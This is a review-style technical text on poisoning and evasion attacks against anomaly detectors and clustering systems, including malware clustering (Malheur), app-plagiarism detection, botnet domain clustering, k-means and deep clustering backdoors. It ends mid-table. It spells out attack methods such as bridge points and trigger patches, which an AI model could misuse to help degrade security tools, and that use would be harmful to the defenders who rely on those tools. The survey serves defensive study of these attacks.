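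They are less confident about sanitisation, a defence that trains many small detectors on separate parts of the data and discards anything that one of them flags. An attacker who knows the small detectors can craft requests that all of them accept.

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute certificates for a running average when the attacker sees every update and supplies a fixed share v of the points. The attacker's points must stay within a fixed distance of the true mean, whereas Kloft and Laskov's ball moves with the centroid. This matters when v is large. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, the expected drift settles at v radii instead of v/(1 − v), so even an attacker who supplies every point cannot be expected to shift the average by more than one radius. A detector could enforce the fixed limit by learning only from requests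 near its original centre, but then it could not follow genuine changes beyond that distance.

### Face recognition and neighbour-based detectors

Some face recognition systems have the same weakness, because they update a stored template as the user ages. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues attacked a system that stores the average of ten images of each person. The attacker claims to be the victim and shows the camera a series of printed faces, each slightly more like the attacker's own.

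They tested all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim among 40 people. With the averaging rule, most attacks replaced the victim's template completely after 10 to 20 images. After only five images, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, while the victim could still log in about as often as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker close to 50% of the time for most victims. Replacing the template took many more images in a system that never discarded old images, though its error rate also rose noticeably within the first few. The system updated a template only after a very high-confidence match, so in ordinary use most templates never changed, yet the attack still worked. No genuine images arrived during the attacks, so these results correspond to v = 100%.

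Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, found that the attack also works on systems with several templates per person and other matching methods, and when the attacker knows less.

Much smaller amounts of poisoned data may compromise other kinds of intrusion detector. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports backdoors planted by altering a single feature in 0.0005% to 1% of the training data. For some features, the attack came close to its maximum success rate at the lowest of these poisoning rates. These backdoors rely on a trigger and do not shift a centre, so capping the attacker's share at 5% would not protect against them.

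A k-NN anomaly detector flags a request if its k-th nearest stored request is more than r away. If it stores every request it accepts, it is also easier to poison than a centroid. The attacker sends k copies of a request at the edge of the accepted region, which extends the region r further. With k = 5, three such steps take 15 requests, however many genuine requests the detector holds. The attacker may need more steps than against a centroid, because r is a distance between neighbours and may be much smaller than the radius of a ball around all the data. But genuine traffic does not pull the region back, so as long as the detector keeps the attacker's points, limiting the attacker to a small share of the traffic only delays the attack.

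Defenders can also use the distance to the k-th neighbour to filter suspicious points out of training data, as *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) does. The filter needs its own trusted data, because an attacker who can add to its stored points can poison it too.

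## Merging the clusters of a malware analysis tool

Single linkage joins two clusters as soon as a member of one is close enough to a member of the other, so one added item can merge clusters of any size. By contrast, moving the average of a large data set takes many attack points, because the genuine points still count towards it. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) exploited this weakness of single linkage to attack Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Adding about 30 programs to some 1,570 cut the number of clusters from 40 to five.

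### From recorded behaviour to families

Malware writers can easily produce many variants of one program by compressing or scrambling its code. The variants look different as files but do much the same things when they run. Malheur therefore compares what programs do, in four steps:

1. A sandbox, which is an isolated test system, runs each program and records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system.
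2. Malheur turns the record into a vector. Each coordinate stands for a short sequence of recorded events and is 1 if the sequence occurs and 0 if it does not. Malheur then scales the vector to length 1, so that programs with long and short records can be compared fairly.
3. It clusters the vectors by single or complete linkage and cuts the tree at a chosen distance.
4. It assigns later programs to these clusters by the nearest-neighbour rule.

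The 2014 study used single linkage and sequences of just one event. If two programs trigger a and b kinds of event and have c of them in common, the distance between their vectors is then

√(2 − 2c/√(ab)).

Two programs with 20 kinds of event each are 0.45 apart if they share 18 and 0.63 apart if they share 16. The cut-off on the main data set was 0.49, so they would join directly only in the first case.

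If two families merge, a detection signature for the combined cluster can rely only on behaviour they share, which harmless programs may also show. Biggio and colleagues expect merged families to lower detection rates or raise false alarms, and to make it harder to find the right removal tool for an infected machine.

### Spoiling the clusters or hiding in one

The attack on Malheur follows the framework that Biggio and colleagues set out in 2013. The framework specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then treats the attack as an optimisation problem. If the attacker is unsure about the data or the algorithm, the best attack is the one with the highest expected score over the possibilities.

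An attacker can target the system's availability, its integrity or its users' privacy. Poisoning attacks availability by spoiling the whole grouping, and obfuscation attacks integrity by hiding chosen samples. A privacy attack extracts information about users from the clustered data.

In poisoning, the attacker can add up to m items and wants the original items to end up in clusters as different as possible from before. To measure the difference, let Y be a table with a row for each original item and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the item belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product YYᵀ then has a 1 for every two items that share a cluster. If Y′ is the table after the attack, the damage is

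‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

the square root of the number of entries that differ. Merging {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} puts nine new pairs together. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the damage is √18, or 4.24. The added items do not count.

In obfuscation, the attacker starts with particular samples and can move each by at most a set distance. The attacker aims to place these samples inside an existing cluster without changing how the other items are clustered. The 2013 method moves each sample straight towards the nearest member of the target cluster, stopping at the limit.

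### Bridge points

Suppose single linkage joins clusters that are at most 3 apart. The clusters {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} are 6 apart, measured from 2 to 8, so they stay separate. An item added at 5, called a bridge point, is exactly 3 from both clusters, so all seven items become one cluster.

A wider gap needs a chain of bridge points. With n points evenly spaced across a gap g, there are n + 1 steps of length g/(n + 1), and no step may exceed the joining distance t. The attacker therefore needs

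⌈g/t⌉ − 1

points. A gap of 10 with a joining distance of 3 takes three points, each step being 2.5 long. Halving the joining distance roughly doubles the cost of a wide bridge, but it may also break up genuine families.

An analyst who notices the merger might try a lower cut, but this does not always recover the original clusters. For example, the clusters {0, 2, 4} and {7, 9, 11} are 3 apart. Adding one point at 5.5 creates links of 1.5 across the gap, which are shorter than the links of 2 inside the clusters. Any cut at 2 or above puts everything together. A cut between 1.5 and 2 keeps 4 and 7 together and separates each of the other four original items. By the damage measure, the best remaining choice is to cut below 1.5, which leaves every item on its own.

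### Choosing the next bridge

With many clusters, the attacker has to decide which ones to join. Trying every combination of added items would take too long, and there is no formula for how the clustering will change. The 2013 attack therefore adds one point at a time and considers only a few places for it. If the current cut gives k clusters, the candidates are the midpoints of the k − 1 links that join those clusters at greater distances in the tree.

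Biggio and colleagues compared three ways to rank these candidates:

- **Best** adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering and keeps the one that does the most damage. With 40 clusters, choosing the first point takes 39 runs.
- **Hard** assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters it lies between and calculates the damage from that, without any trial runs. At the first step, merging clusters of 100 and 50 items changes 5,000 pairs, whereas merging 100 items with a single one changes 100, so the attack prefers large clusters.
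- **Soft** also avoids trial runs, but replaces each item's membership with probabilities that depend on how close it is to the members of each cluster. This smooths out the sudden jumps in the damage score, and can favour a bridge between large clusters that will take several points to complete.

Choosing the best-ranked candidate at each step may not produce the best overall attack. The Best version skips a point that has no effect by itself, even when that point could be the first half of a very damaging bridge.

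### Experiments on curves, malware and digits

The 2013 experiments assumed an attacker with full knowledge, but they also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. After each added point, the algorithm could choose the cut whose clusters were closest to those from the clean data. A real analyst has no clean clustering for comparison, so the damage under an ordinary cut could be greater.

The first data set had 80 points in two banana-shaped groups on a plane, and the algorithm initially divided them into four clusters. The second had 475 malware samples, described by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The third had 330 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6. The attacker's share of the data reached 20%, 5% and 1% respectively.

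The table gives averages over five runs. "Split" is the largest number of final clusters that contain members of one original cluster. "Merge" is the largest number of original clusters with members in one final cluster. A value of 1 means no damage of that kind.

| Attack | Bananas: split | Bananas: merge | Malware: split | Malware: merge | Digits: split | Digits: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
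| Random point | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of several random points | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge, Best | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge, Soft | 3.85 | 1.22 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge, Hard | 3.75 | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 34.0 | 1.02 |

The bridges mostly split clusters, because the defender could lower the cut to keep the original clusters apart. On the malware, the Soft version did the most damage by the end and left 20 to 25 clusters. It chose bridges that were too long for one point to complete.

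The digit clusters were far easier to disrupt. Adding just two images, 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters to 100, the maximum the experiment allowed. Random images had no effect, because in 784 dimensions they lie far from everything else and each forms its own cluster. High dimension therefore protects against randomly placed points but not against carefully chosen ones. The first bridge images looked like blends of the two digits they were meant to connect.

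In the obfuscation test, the attacker added 100 images of the digit 3 and tried to hide them among the 6s. When the attacker could move each image by an l2 distance of about 3 to 4, the algorithm returned exactly the three clusters the attacker wanted, and the altered images still looked much like 3s. The attack was less successful when larger changes were allowed. The most heavily altered 3s moved so far towards the 6s that they no longer formed a bridge to the other 3s, and the algorithm could separate the two groups again. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker might alter only a few 3s and use them as a bridge for the rest, but they did not test this.

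### The attack on Malheur

On a line, the attacker can put a bridge point anywhere, but against Malheur, some program's recorded behaviour has to produce the required vector. The program must also still be malware, or analysts might discard it before clustering. Removing system calls could break the program, so the attack only adds them. A program can easily make extra calls that serve no purpose.

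These restrictions rule out the ordinary midpoint, which would require coordinates halfway between present and absent. The attack instead copies whichever of the two neighbouring programs triggers fewer kinds of event, then adds kinds that only the other program triggers until the copy is about equally far from both. If two programs each trigger 20 kinds of event and share 16 of them, adding the second program's other four kinds to a copy of the first gives a program with 24. This program is 0.42 from each original, below the cut-off of 0.49, so it joins two programs that were 0.63 apart.

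One such bridge can connect two programs with the same number of event types if they share at least 71% of them. Without a bridge, they would need to share 88%. If the attacker could choose any vector of length 1 as the bridge, sharing 55% would be enough. Requiring the bridge to be a real program therefore makes the attack harder, but the attacker can still merge many clusters.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 3,131 malware samples collected up to 2009 and on 657 samples from five families common in 2013. They used half of each set to find the cut-off that best recovered the known families, and attacked the clustering of the other half. The attacker knew the data and the cut-off.

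On the older samples, the Best version reduced 40 clusters to five after adding 2% extra samples, and to one after adding 5%. The Hard and Soft versions needed slightly more samples but much less computation. Unlike in 2013, the cut-off stayed fixed, so the bridges merged clusters instead of causing them to split. Adding random calls to random samples had no effect.

The researchers also tried an attack that used the true family names to choose the most damaging bridges. It did about as much damage as the Best version, which used only the clusters, so an attacker does not need to know which samples belong to which family.

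The attack was weaker on the 2013 samples and stalled before merging all the clusters. Many of the best available bridge programs were still too far from their neighbours and formed their own clusters. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attacker had fewer options because there were fewer features, but the difference was small (78 features against 85). The distances between the families may matter more.

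Even so, the damage score on the 2013 samples reached 250, which means that about 31,000 pairs of samples changed their grouping, or 58% of all pairs among the 329 samples. The paper describes the score as 250 pairs, but its formula counts each pair twice and then takes a square root.

An attacker without access to the analyst's data would have to collect similar samples and guess the cut-off. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high, since it only makes the bridges denser than necessary. The experiments did not measure how many extra samples this would take.

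### Complete linkage

Malheur can also use complete linkage, which prevents the simple bridge by measuring the distance between clusters by their farthest members. The farthest members of {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} are 10 apart, and adding a point at 5 does not change that distance. With a fixed cut at 3, adding points cannot put two items more than 3 apart in the same cluster.

An attacker can still split clusters. Suppose items at 0 and 2 form a cluster under the same cut, and the attacker adds one at 3.5. The item at 2 is 1.5 from the new item and 2 from the item at 0, so it joins the new item first. The item at 0 is now 3.5 from the farthest member of the new cluster, which is beyond the cut, so it ends up alone.

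Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) present an attack designed for complete linkage in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* and report that it works on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Switching to complete linkage therefore makes an attacker change method. With a fixed cut, it also limits how different the members of a cluster can be, but it does not keep malware families intact.

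### DBSCAN and copied apps

DBSCAN requires a minimum number of items within its radius before a cluster can grow, so a thin chain of bridge points may not be enough to merge two clusters. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) calculated how many more points an attacker needs as a result. Their target was AnDarwin, a tool that had collected 265,000 Android apps from 17 markets to find plagiarism. It clusters apps with similar code and looks for clusters with apps by more than one author.

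AnDarwin represents an app as a set of code features. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either, and two apps are neighbours if this is at least T. Consider two apps with equally many features and none in common. The attacker builds a chain between them by replacing a fraction x of the first app's features with features of the second at each step. Successive apps then have a similarity of (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T), so the chain has 1/x steps and needs

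(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

added apps, rounded up. This is two apps for T = 0.5 and eight for T = 0.8. Similar apps need fewer. If one app is much larger than the other, the attacker first adds features to the smaller one in stages, which takes a number of apps that grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio.

This chain works when the minimum number of points is 2 or 3, because each added app has itself and two neighbours within reach. For larger minimums, the apps must be closer together. Crussell and Kegelmeyer derive the new spacing in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*. With T = 0.5, a minimum of 5 raises the number of apps from two to five, and a minimum of 9 raises it to 11. The attacker may also need to add apps at the two ends, up to twice the minimum in total, to make both end points core points. The number of apps needed grows roughly in proportion to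 the minimum, so a stricter setting slows the attack but does not prevent it.

The added apps do not need to do anything useful, because AnDarwin examines code without running it and an app can contain features that never execute. On a test set of 1,394 apps in 273 clusters, a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the analyst may waste time on false alarms or give up on the tool.

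### Grouping the domains of botnets

Some clustering tools work on connections instead of coordinates. One is Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one attacker's control. To find their controller, many infected machines generate long lists of domain names each day, most of which do not exist, and look them up until one works. Pleiades links each computer to the non-existent names it looked up and clusters names that the same computers requested. A classifier then identifies the malware family from the spelling of the names in each cluster.

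In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked their own version of Pleiades, using 12 days of traffic from a telecommunications company, which covered about 262,000 computers a day. Their weakest attacker knew only the infected machines and public information.

The first attack adds noise by having the infected machines that look up each malware name also look up an invented name made of ordinary words. Both names then have exactly the same connections, so no method that uses only the graph can tell them apart. At least half of each cluster becomes noise, and the classifier no longer recognises the spelling. The attack increased the number of clusters it mislabelled from one of 267 to all of them. It also worked against two other graph clustering methods.

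Doubling the number of non-existent names that infected machines looked up hardly changed the rank of 91% of them, because they already looked up more such names than 95% of all computers in the network. The others rose on average from the 70th to the 89th percentile, so the extra lookups could make them easier to spot.

The second attack makes the group too small for Pleiades to separate from the others. Pleiades compresses the table of computers and names into a few dozen dimensions, which keeps the largest patterns and loses small ones, so names from small groups end up in one huge, mixed cluster. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a group of ten infected machines and 618 names. The attacker could hide the group by using only 380 names, while keeping all ten machines. Even an attacker who chose the number of names and connections at random would have succeeded about 75% of the time.

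These attacks need less knowledge than the bridge attacks on Malheur. The attacker does not have to find the gap between two clusters, because the infected machines determine which names belong together.

Chen and colleagues also tested defences. When they kept 200 dimensions instead of 35, the attacker had to cut the 618 names to 60. Adjusting such settings against simulated attacks reduced the attack's success rate to 25%. Retraining the classifier on noisy clusters restored its accuracy to 98% on the two other clustering methods, up from 2% and 0.8%. But retraining also raised the false alarm rate for most families, and it protects only against the kind of noise the defender has already seen.

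### Finding the bridge points

Crussell and Kegelmeyer tried to remove added apps before clustering. They simulated attacks on one part of the data, trained a classifier to recognise the added apps by how isolated they were, and applied it to another part. Training on only five simulated merges led to almost complete recovery when the attacker merged clusters in random order. Recovery was less stable when the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps and made many merges. In each test, the simulated attacker chose clusters in the same way as the real one, but a defender would not usually know the attacker's method. An attacker who knew about the filter could also surround each bridge point with similar apps to make it less isolated.

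Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, measure how much structure the cluster tree contains and reject any new sample that sharply changes that measure. The measure counts spanning trees, which are ways to connect all the items with the fewest possible links.

The points {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} have 1,296 possible spanning trees, but only 81 fit the two clusters, meaning they connect each cluster internally and use a single link between them. Clusters contain more information when fewer trees fit them. If the detector ignores differences below a distance of 3, adding a point at 5 removes the distinction between the clusters. All 1,296 trees then fit, so the information measure falls to zero and the detector rejects the point.

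In simulations, this worked very well on 51 points with a strong hierarchy and less well on 60 points in two banana shapes. Guralnik and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not test it on malware.

The method has two weaknesses that a larger test would need to examine. First, a genuine new variant can also lie between two families, so rejecting every bridge would discard some of the samples that analysts most want to see. Second, the early points in a long chain stay isolated and merge nothing, so the detector would accept them and reject only the last one. A single genuine sample could then close the remaining gap.

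## Attacks on k-means and on deep clustering

Bridge points exploit a weakness in linkage methods, but k-means has a different one. Because it relies on averages, a single distant point can take up a whole cluster. Suppose k-means divides 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 into two clusters. The best split is {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}, where the squared distances to the two centres add up to 4. An attacker then adds a point at 21. If it joins the second cluster, that cluster's centre moves from 9 to 12 and the sum rises to 112. The best split now puts 21 in its own cluster and the six original points together, which gives a sum of 100.

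### One outlier is enough

The usual k-means procedure may not find this split. If it starts from the old centres, 1 and 9, it keeps the old groups, because 8 is still closer to 12 than to 1. A common precaution is to run the procedure from several random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared distances, which would probably find the new split. A better search therefore makes this attack more likely to work. If the added point lies beyond 33, it ends up alone in its cluster even when the procedure starts from the old centres.

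Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an average, one bad point is enough, however large the data set. (The intrusion detector's centre moved slowly only because the detector rejected distant requests.) García-Escudero and Gordaliza, in *Robustness Properties of k Means and Trimmed k Means* (1999), showed that k-means is just as fragile, and that a penalty that grows more slowly than the squared distance does not fix this. If the penalty is the plain distance, the point at 21 no longer changes the best split, but any point beyond 29 still does.

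The breakdown point describes the centres, but an analyst usually cares more about which items are grouped together. Hennig, in *Dissolution Point and Isolation Robustness* (2008), therefore asked how many added points it takes to dissolve a cluster. The similarity between an old cluster and a new one is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one, ignoring the added points. The old cluster has dissolved if its similarity to every new cluster is at most one half. In the example, {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} each have a similarity of 3/6 to the merged cluster, so a single added point dissolves both.

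Asking for three clusters would isolate the point at 21 and restore the original groups. But the attacker could then add a second point at −11, and the best split into three would put each outlier in its own cluster and merge the six original points again.

### Trimming the outliers

Trimmed k-means discards a fixed share of the points. It chooses these points and the centres together to minimise the sum of squared distances from the remaining points to their nearest centres. If it can discard one of the seven points in the example, it drops the point at 21 and returns the original clusters. García-Escudero and Gordaliza confirmed that trimming makes k-means more robust, although the number of bad points it can withstand depends on how clearly the data fall into k groups.

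The protection can fail if the attacker adds more points than the method discards. For example, if the attacker adds points at 21 and 22 and the method still discards only one point, the result that minimizes the clustering objective keeps both attack points as a cluster and discards a genuine point, either 0 or 10.

Trimming also discards genuine points when there is no attack, because it always removes its full share of the data. From the six original points, it would drop one at the edge of a group. In real data, it might discard a small but genuine cluster, such as a new malware family. It is also unlikely to remove an attack point that lies among the genuine data.

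### Moving samples that nobody has altered

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, designed an attack that alters one sample, without making it an outlier, to make other samples change cluster. They call these other samples spill-over samples.

Suppose a k-means cluster has 11 members on a line with their centre at 0, and the other cluster's centre is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker moves a member of the first cluster from 4 to 10. The second centre does not move, because the new point lands on it, but the average of the first cluster's ten remaining members is now −0.4. The boundary shifts to 4.8, so an untouched sample at 4.9 changes cluster.

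In general, let c₁ and c₂ be the centres and n₁ the size of the first cluster. The attacker moves a sample x, which lies on the side of c₁ that faces c₂, onto c₂. The first centre then becomes

c₁′ = c₁ − (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1).

An untouched sample y on the same side of c₁ as x changes cluster if

|y − c₂|² − |y − c₁|² < |c₁ − c₁′|² + 2(y − c₁) · (c₁ − c₁′).

For the sample at 4.9, the left side is 2.00 and the right side is 4.08. The theorem does not guarantee that such a sample exists, because if the clusters are far apart, there may be no samples between the old and new boundaries. The shift shrinks as the cluster grows, from 0.2 with 11 members to 0.002 with 1,001. But a larger cluster may have more samples near the boundary, so the number that spill over may not fall.

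Chhabra and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows only roughly how the defender measures distance. For this case, they proved only that spill-over remains possible, not that it must happen.

Moving a sample to the other centre could change it beyond recognition, so the practical attack limits the change to each feature. It picks the sample in one cluster that is closest to the other cluster's centre, tries a range of changes, and reruns the clustering after each to score the damage. It then fits a smooth surface to these scores to choose the next change. The attacker needs the data and the resulting clusters, but does not need to know the algorithm.

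To keep the altered sample inconspicuous, Chhabra and colleagues limited its distance from each cluster's average, relative to that cluster's spread. For images, they measured this distance for each pixel and used the largest value. They set the limits so that at least about a tenth of the data was more unusual by this measure than the altered sample.

They tested k-means and Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that always makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance.

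| Data | Method | Size of attacked cluster | Samples that changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 79 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 209 | 5 |
| 4s and 1s, 8 by 8 pixels | Ward | 181 | 24 |
| 9s and 8s, 8 by 8 pixels | Ward | 164 | 21 |
| MNIST 4s and 1s | Ward | 192 | 11 |
| MNIST 3s and 2s | Ward | 176 | 2 |

The k-means figures include the altered sample, so only one other wheat kernel and four other hand postures spilled over. Ward's method did much worse on the small digits, possibly because it never undoes a merge, so one altered sample can send a whole branch of the tree into the wrong cluster.

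The altered digits were easier to detect than the outlier test suggested. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, found that some pixels exceeded the maximum brightness, which a simple range check would detect. When they capped these values at the maximum, the number of samples that changed cluster fell from 24 to 21 for the small 4s and 1s, and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST digits.

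### Genetic attacks

*Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) attacks k-means and three other clustering algorithms with a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and randomly mutating its earlier attempts. The attack makes the same change to a small group of samples near a boundary. In a demonstration with 5,000 artificial points, it shifted 50 of them by 0.49 in each coordinate. The damage score, on the pair-counting measure used in the malware attacks, was 730.87. This corresponds to 54 points changing cluster, so at least four points that the attack had not shifted also changed cluster.

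Cinà and colleagues developed a more flexible version that can change each sample differently. The attacker chooses which samples to alter and sets the largest change to any feature. The search starts with one random pattern of changes, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an earlier pattern, favouring the more successful ones, and mix it with the latest pattern.
2. Randomly change some entries and set a few to zero.
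3. Rerun the clustering and score the result. A good pattern makes the new clusters differ from the old ones while changing few features by small amounts.

To save time, the search pushes features only toward the target cluster's centre. It used just 110 queries in the experiments. Cinà and colleagues proved that the search will eventually find the best pattern, but this is true of any search that always has some chance of trying every pattern, and it doesn't guarantee a good result within 110 queries.

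The genetic attack altered only one sample and did at least as well as the 2019 spill-over attack in most tests. The biggest improvement was on the MNIST 3s and 2s, where the older attack had changed 413 pixels to move two samples. With the same limit per pixel, the genetic attack changed about 30 pixels and moved 12. The older attack therefore moved so few samples because its search was weak, not because the clusters were robust.

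Cinà and colleagues also altered many samples at once in sets of clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 photographs and newspaper articles. The clusters became steadily less accurate as the changes grew. Spectral clustering, which groups items using a graph of their similarities, was less robust than k-means, especially on the photographs, which they clustered using features from a neural network. Running k-means 20 times and keeping the result with the best-separated clusters did not stop the attack on the articles.

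Images of boots altered to fool k-means also fooled support vector machines, random forests and a neural network, all trained to classify clothing. This is not very surprising, since the attack pushes the images towards the average shirt. The result also doesn't show that an attack on one clustering algorithm works on another, which matters more to an attacker who doesn't know the defender's algorithm.

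In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) study how attacks transfer between clustering algorithms and use this to speed up genetic attacks. Reclustering a large data set for every attempt is slow, so they create the poisoned data using a surrogate, FISHDBC, which can update its clusters without starting again. They then use that data against HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm related to DBSCAN, and report that the attack is effective and efficient.

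### When convex clustering stays the same

A failed search does not prove that a clustering is robust. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, derived a guarantee for convex clustering, which gives every item xᵢ its own representative yᵢ and minimises

½ Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

The first sum keeps each representative near its item, and the second pulls the representatives together. Items whose representatives coincide form a cluster. Unlike k-means, this problem has only one solution, so the result does not depend on where the search starts.

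The guarantee is simple for two clusters on a line when all the weights wᵢⱼ are 1. The grouping is certain if γ meets two conditions:

- It is at least the width of each cluster divided by that cluster's number of items.
- It is less than the distance between the clusters' averages divided by the total number of items.

For the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}, any γ from 2 up to, but not including, 2.75 meets both conditions.

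Zheng and Li calculate that an attacker who moves the item at 10 cannot change the grouping as long as the item stays between 8.8 and 22.67. This range applies only if the user picks a suitable γ after the attack. If γ stays at 2.5, the guarantee covers only positions from 9 to 19, and if it stays at 2, the guarantee doesn't cover any move to the left. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a clustering may stay the same even if it doesn't meet them.

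### Measuring the damage

Zheng and Li also examined the pair-counting damage score, whose square is 2s(n − s) when s of n items switch between two clusters. The squared score rises until half the items have switched, then falls. With five items in groups of four and one, moving either two or three items out of the larger group gives a squared score of 12.

The score behaves this way because it ignores the clusters' names. If 90 of 100 items switch between two clusters, the resulting groups are the same as if only the other ten had switched, but with the names swapped. Ignoring the names is reasonable if an analyst only wants to know which items belong together. But if the analyst has linked each cluster to a different malware removal tool, 90 files get the wrong one.

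Other studies use different measures. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its true class, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a perfect match. Cinà and colleagues compared the clusters before and after an attack using a version of NMI that corrects for chance. Clustering accuracy pairs each cluster with a class and counts the items whose true class matches their cluster's. In their experiments, Zheng and Li found that a measure based on the share of item pairs on which two groupings agree was suitable for judging attacks, but that NMI was not. Success rates based on different measures are not directly comparable.

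### Attacks on fairness

An attacker may also want to make clusters unfair. When organisations cluster people, for example to decide who gets a loan or an interview, they may require a similar mix of social groups in every cluster. A common measure is balance, the lowest ratio of the smaller group's size to the larger group's size across all clusters.

Suppose a fair algorithm divides four women and four men into two clusters, each with two women and two men, so the balance is 1. An attacker then changes the records so that one woman appears as a man and one man as a woman. The algorithm can still produce two clusters that are balanced in the altered records, while one actually contains three women and one man and the other contains one woman and three men, so the true balance is 1/3.

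In *Robust Fair Clustering*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2023) made leading fair clustering methods much less fair by changing the recorded group of a small share of people. They did this without knowing how the methods worked. They also proposed a defence that combines several clusterings and was much more robust to their attack.

### Deep clustering models

Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn images into features that are easier to cluster. The trained model stays fixed and assigns each new image to a cluster, so an attacker can use evasion instead of poisoning.

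Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attack a deep clustering model with a generator, a second neural network that produces a small change for any image. The generator is trained to shift the clustering model's probabilities as far as possible, with a penalty for changes above a size limit. A third network is trained to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make its changes look natural. The attacker knows the data set and can see the clustering model's probabilities, but does not know which model produced them.

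The table shows clustering accuracy before and after the attack on six models. RUC is an add-on designed to make deep clustering more robust.

| Model | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | STL-10: before | STL-10: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% | 10% | 85% | 12% |
| MiCE | 83% | 44% | 62% | 43% |
| NNM | 84% | 41% | 81% | 25% |
| SCAN | 82% | 48% | 79% | 22% |
| SPICE | 92% | 36% | 94% | 16% |
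| RUC | 90% | 33% | 87% | 30% |

Both data sets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The altered images mostly ended up in a few clusters. For SPICE on STL-10, most went into the cat cluster. Images made to fool one model often fooled the others too, although attacks did not transfer well between SPICE and CC.

Training the generator took thousands of queries. Chhabra and colleagues consider this a small number, but each query was a batch of 256 images, so even 2,000 queries involve about half a million images. Once trained, the generator can alter new images of the same kind without further queries.

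Neither of the two defences tested worked well. Fooling RUC required larger changes to the images, but these were still fairly small. An anomaly detector caught only 12% to 19% of the altered images on average, depending on the data set.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. The service returns only cluster labels, so they trained a generator against their own CC model and sent its images to Face++. The test used ten photographs each of 28 people. The service's NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62, and most of the altered faces landed in the clusters of two people. Because the researchers altered every photograph in the album and had trained their model on the same collection of faces, the result doesn't show how well someone could hide by altering only their own pictures.

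### Clustering with images and text

Newer clustering methods start from models trained on both images and text, and some use words to help separate the clusters. Hu, Peng and colleagues (*VLM4Cluster*, September 2026) compared 17 clustering methods, eight of which used language in this way. They fitted each method on unaltered images, then tested it on images with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

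Among the nine methods that don't use language, the highest average scores under attack across 15 data sets were 56.5% for NMI and 47.3% for accuracy. Six of the eight language-assisted methods matched or beat the best result without language on at least two of the three measures.

However, the language-assisted methods lost about the same share of their original scores as the other methods. For example, a method that falls from 80% to 56% would still beat one that falls from 70% to 49%, but both would have lost 30% of their original score. Hu and colleagues conclude that language generally raises a method's score under attack without making the method less sensitive to the attack. They used a general-purpose attack called AnyAttack, so attacks designed for particular clustering methods might do more damage.

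### Backdoors in contrastive clustering

Contrastive clustering makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops or colours, and trains a network to give both copies similar features and the same cluster. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues showed in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) that this training makes it easy to plant a backdoor. If an attacker adds a small patch to some images and the patch survives in both copies, the network can easily match the copies by the patch. Images with the same patch then tend to end up in the same cluster, even though the network is trained without labels.

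In the main experiments, each class had its own patch during training, and the model was then tested on images with a different class's patch. The table shows the accuracy of the CC model for three shares of poisoned training images.

| Data | 5%: clean | 5%: patched | 10%: clean | 10%: patched | 20%: clean | 20%: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
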